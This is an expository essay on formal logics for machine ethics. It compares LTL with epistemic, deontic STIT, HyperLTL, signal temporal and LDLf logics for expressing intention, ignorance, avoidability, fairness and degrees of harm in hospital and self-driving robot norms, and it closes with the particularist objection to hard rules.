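Suppose a factory fills some vials with a drug other than the one on the label, and robots on two wards each give one to a patient. On the first ward, nothing suggested a problem. On the second, the robot ignored a pharmacy warning about that factory's vials. If e means that the robot gives a patient the wrong drug, both traces are {e} and both violate G ¬e, so the formula does not distinguish the robot that had no warning from the one that ignored it.

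Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, discuss a similar pair of cases from the philosopher Rik Peels. In both, a parent unknowingly gives a child chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. A parent with no reason for suspicion is blameless. A parent who has heard about poisonings nearby and finds the bar already open is partly to blame, though less than one who knows about the poison.

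Kubyshkina and colleagues introduce an operator, Ign, for ignorance that fully excuses an agent. Ign e is true if e is true and e is true in no other scenario the agent considers. A scenario may also leave e neither true nor false, which covers an agent that has never thought about the matter. Because of the pharmacy's warning, the robot considers a scenario in which the vial is wrong, so Ign e is true only on the first ward.

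The truth condition for Ign e doesn't depend on why the agent never considered the possibility. A robot built with no way to represent a wrong vial would satisfy Ign e every time it gave the wrong vial, even though its designer was careless.

Beliefs can also determine what a norm requires. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* uses B c for "the agent believes c" and B̂ c for "the agent believes c is possible". If r means that a self-driving car moves right and c that a cyclist is there, two different bans are:

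- O(¬r|B c): do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there.
- O(¬r|B̂ c): do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

An unsure car may move right under the first ban but not under the second. A car can also avoid the first ban by not looking, since the ban applies only once the car forms the belief that triggers it. The second ban has no such loophole, but on the ward it would forbid almost every dose, because the camera can never rule out a wrong vial. Belief is all-or-nothing in this logic, so a risk of 8 in a million is treated the same as a risk of 40%.

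The same paper separates compliance judged by the agent's beliefs from compliance judged by the facts. Suppose a car must move right for an emergency vehicle, with weight 1, and must not move right if a cyclist is there, with weight 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but is unsure whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right incurs a penalty of 2, while staying incurs a penalty of 1, so the car stays. If there was no cyclist, moving right would have incurred no penalty, so the car broke a norm although it chose well given its beliefs. The two judgements always agree if every norm's condition concerns the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are correct.

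### Avoidability

Suppose two robots ignore a fall that nobody else reports. Their traces are the same even if only one robot had a working radio and could have got help.

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, use LTLf to describe the outcome and add strategies to describe the alternatives. Let play(σ, τ) be the trace that results when the robot follows strategy σ and the environment follows τ. The robot is passively responsible for an outcome ω if

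play(σ, τ) satisfies ω, and for some other strategy σ′, play(σ′, τ) satisfies ¬ω.

If ω is F(a ∧ G ¬b), which describes a fall that nobody reports, only the robot with the working radio is responsible.

De Giacomo and colleagues use a gardening robot to show why passive responsibility is a weak kind of responsibility. Suppose a plant needs watering exactly once, but the robot waters it in the morning and rain waters it again in the evening. The robot is passively responsible because doing nothing would have prevented the second watering. But it didn't know that rain was coming, and in dry weather doing nothing would have left the plant unwatered. They therefore define inexcusable passive responsibility, which requires an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and is at least as good as what the agent did, whatever the environment does. The robot is not inexcusably responsible,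 because it had no such alternative.

A log records what the environment did, but not what it would have done if the robot had acted differently. When only a log is available, the robot is responsible under the definition of responsibility if it would be responsible for at least one environment strategy consistent with the log. If the log omits the state of the radio, both robots are responsible for the missed alert.

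Temporal deontic STIT logic builds ability into the duty itself. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine X and U with the STIT operator and an operator O_i for what agent i ought to do. With r now standing for the robot, the duty to report falls is

G(a → O_r [r] F b)

O_i φ is true if φ holds on every history left open by the actions that i is allowed to take. At least one available action is always allowed, so the robot with the broken radio, which has no action that guarantees an alert, has no such duty. If calling takes several steps, even the other robot has no duty under this formula, because it could still break off the call after any single action. An engineer would then need a STIT operator for strategies.

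In some STIT logics, the broken radio does not excuse the robot. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) starts from models in which the agents may be unable to achieve the ideal outcome through any combination of their choices.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied a STIT logic to part of Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars and found that the rules let a car facilitate an accident. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions guarantee, and "best" depends on numerical values that the engineer assigns to histories. To derive a ban on unprescribed drugs, the engineer has to choose values under which every best action avoids those drugs.

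A probabilistic version can express the risk limit that LTL cannot. In the logic of Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 5% limit for a shift of about 100 steps is

⊗[r cstit: P_[0, 0.05](⊤ U^≤100 e)]

This means the robot ought to see to it that the probability of e within 100 steps is at most 5%. The algorithm improves a policy under such a constraint, but it may stop at one that is better than similar policies without being the best overall.

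### Equal treatment

Suppose a robot reports falls at once for patients who speak the staff's language and one step later for everyone else. Every fall (a) leads to an alert (b), so every trace satisfies G(a → F b). The unfairness appears only when someone compares traces.

Let n mean "the patient does not speak the staff's language", and consider three robots, each with two possible traces:

| Robot | Patient speaks the language | Patient does not | Equal treatment? |
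|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | {a, b} | {a, b, n} | yes |
| Always late | {a}, {b} | {a, n}, {b} | yes |
| Prompt for some | {a, b} | {a, n}, {b} | no |

A robot satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. If both fair robots satisfy a formula, so do all four traces in their rows. The unfair robot's traces are among these four, so it satisfies the formula too.

A requirement that compares traces is called a hyperproperty. HyperLTL, from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), extends LTL with quantifiers over traces:

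∀π ∀π′ (G(a_π ↔ a_π′) → G(b_π ↔ b_π′))

If falls occur at the same steps in any two traces π and π′, alerts must also occur at the same steps in both traces. The unfair robot violates this requirement. *CertiFair* (2022) takes the same approach to the fairness of neural networks, since detecting that a network treats similar people differently requires comparing its outputs on more than one input.

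The formula may be too strict, because it also forbids a faster alert for a patient with a head injury. The hospital has to decide which differences justify different treatment and add them to the condition. If both patients fall on the same shift, both falls are on one trace, and ordinary LTL can compare them as long as each patient has separate propositions.

### Degrees of harm

Suppose the limit for a drug is 5 mg and o means "the dose is over the limit". A robot that gives 6 mg and one that gives 50 mg both produce the trace {o}.

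Signal temporal logic replaces propositions with measured quantities, so a rule against doses above 5 mg becomes G(dose ≤ 5). Its quantitative version scores a trace by the smallest value of 5 − dose. A robot whose largest dose is 6 mg scores −1, and one whose largest dose is 50 mg scores −45. Because only the worst step counts, one dose of 50 mg and ten such doses get the same score.

*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) also uses negative numbers for the severity of a breach, but adds them up across norms and steps. Adding them requires weights that set, for example, how many milligrams of overdose are as bad as one disclosure of private data. A supervisory filter makes small corrections to the agent's actions to reduce the total severity. It can allow a small breach if avoiding it would change the action too much, so it does not enforce hard norms.

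### Patterns beyond LTL

LTL cannot express some rules even when obeying and breaking them produce different traces. For example, suppose a robot must turn a bedridden patient at every even-numbered step and may do so at other steps. If u means "the robot turns the patient", the formula u ∧ G(u → X X u) is too strict, because a robot that turns the patient at step 3 must do so again at steps 5, 7 and so on.

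Pierre Wolper proved in 1983, in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, that no LTL formula expresses the rule that u must be true at every even step. Let T_k be the trace on which u is true at every step except k. The robot keeps the rule on T_k exactly when k is odd. Wolper showed that a formula with n copies of X has the same truth value on every T_k with k > n, because each X reaches only one step further ahead and the other operators can't distinguish a long series of identical steps from one that is a step longer. The formula therefore has the same truth value on T_(n+1) and T_(n+2), although the robot keeps the rule on only one of them.

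Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) adds regular expressions, so an engineer can write the rule as [(⊤; ⊤)*] u, which means "after any even number of steps, u". An engineer can also stay with LTL by adding a clock proposition t that is true at even steps and writing G(t → u).

### What the other logics cost

| Distinction | Logic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Deontic cognitive event calculus | It includes first-order logic, so no program can decide every question about what follows |
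| Knowledge | *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic* | Satisfiability is NP-complete without beliefs. If norms depend on the agent's own correct beliefs, standard optimisation software can find the best decision. There are no temporal operators |
| Avoidability | LTLf with strategies | Checking passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the outcome formula and 2EXPTIME-complete (doubly exponential time) in the description of the environment |
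| Duties of agents | Temporal deontic STIT | Decidable. Satisfiability for a related logic is 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Equal treatment | HyperLTL | Comparing all pairs of traces squares the number of states. Satisfiability is undecidable in general |
| Degrees of harm | Signal temporal logic | Scoring a recorded trace is quick, but planning often needs optimisation that can take exponential time |
| Every second step | LDLf | Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as for LTLf |

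*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes a method for checking HyperLTL formulas. The method combines two copies of the system and checks an ordinary LTL formula on the result. This squares the number of states, so a ward model with 1,000 states becomes one with a million.

Testing whether a robot can satisfy an arbitrary LTL formula also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so complexity is not a decisive argument for LTL. A bigger obstacle is that no single logic covers everything. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) notes that systematic work combining knowledge and obligation is still limited. It is probably best for most hospitals to enforce bans with LTL and use the other logics to review incidents, because excuses matter mainly after a breach.

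### Adding propositions for the missing facts

Logically, a better choice of propositions can distinguish the two doctors. If i means "the doctor intends the patient's death", their traces differ, and G(dose → ¬i) forbids only the first doctor's act. This also works in practice when a device can report the missing fact, as a radio can report that it is broken.

For intention and foreseeability, the reply moves the problem into the labelling function. Someone still has to decide what the doctor intended, or which possibilities the robot should have considered, before the formula can be evaluated. An engineer can inspect the goals of a planning program, but a policy learned from rewards may have no explicit goals to inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that moral judgements can influence whether people call an effect intended, so the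 label i might already depend on the verdict it is meant to support.

*Formal Raising*, by Drechsler and Plump (2026), shows how much a program's ethical decisions can depend on the labels in its input. Their program ranks actions by the ethical properties they violate. In one example, an assistant can either use misleading emotional pressure or present the facts and let the user decide. The program picks the second option without any rule about good and bad persuasion, because its input already labels the first as manipulation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a wrong label can make a formally correct decision inappropriate.

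New propositions also have no logical connection to the old ones. In STIT logic, [r]b implies b, because anything the robot sees to is true. If an engineer instead adds a proposition v for "the robot sees to it that a nurse has been alerted", a trace can contain v without b until someone adds G(v → b). For this reason, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that the logic itself should represent agency, ability and obligation. A label for equal treatment is even harder to add, because the labelling function would need information from other traces.

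### The particularist objection

Moral particularists would object to any list of propositions, however long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that they believe there are no moral principles without exceptions, and that whether an act is right depends on the particular combination of features in its context. The hospital has already made exceptions to its ban for emergencies and drug trials, and an exception to the emergency exception for allergies. A particularist would expect the exceptions to continue without end.

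Even W. D. Ross's moderate view conflicts with treating G ¬e as a moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted general principles about prima facie duties, which other duties can outweigh, but saw no use in seeking exceptionless principles about what to do overall. G ¬e is an exceptionless principle of this kind. Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that there are general principles even about what counts for or against an act. For example, if a drug makes a patient sleepy, that counts against giving it in the morning and in favour of giving it at night.

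Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that aren't ultimate. Sleepiness matters only because of its effect on the patient's rest or activities, and the importance of those may not vary. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. But a consideration that always counts against an action can be outweighed, so his reply supports weights better than hard bans.

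A better defence of the ban is that it only has to work better, in a few kinds of case, than letting the robot decide, even if it doesn't capture moral judgement. Suppose giving an unprescribed drug is right in 1 case in 1,000, and the robot misjudges 1% of cases. If it decides for itself, it will wrongly give about 10 drugs per 1,000 cases. Under the ban, it will wrongly withhold one. That mistake could be fatal, so the hospital still needs its exception for emergencies.

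This defence works only where both the rule and its labels are clear. "The robot gives a drug with no entry in the patient's record" is a good candidate for a hard ban, because a pharmacist can check it without making a moral judgement. "The robot deceives a patient" is a poor candidate, even though deceiving patients is usually wrong.
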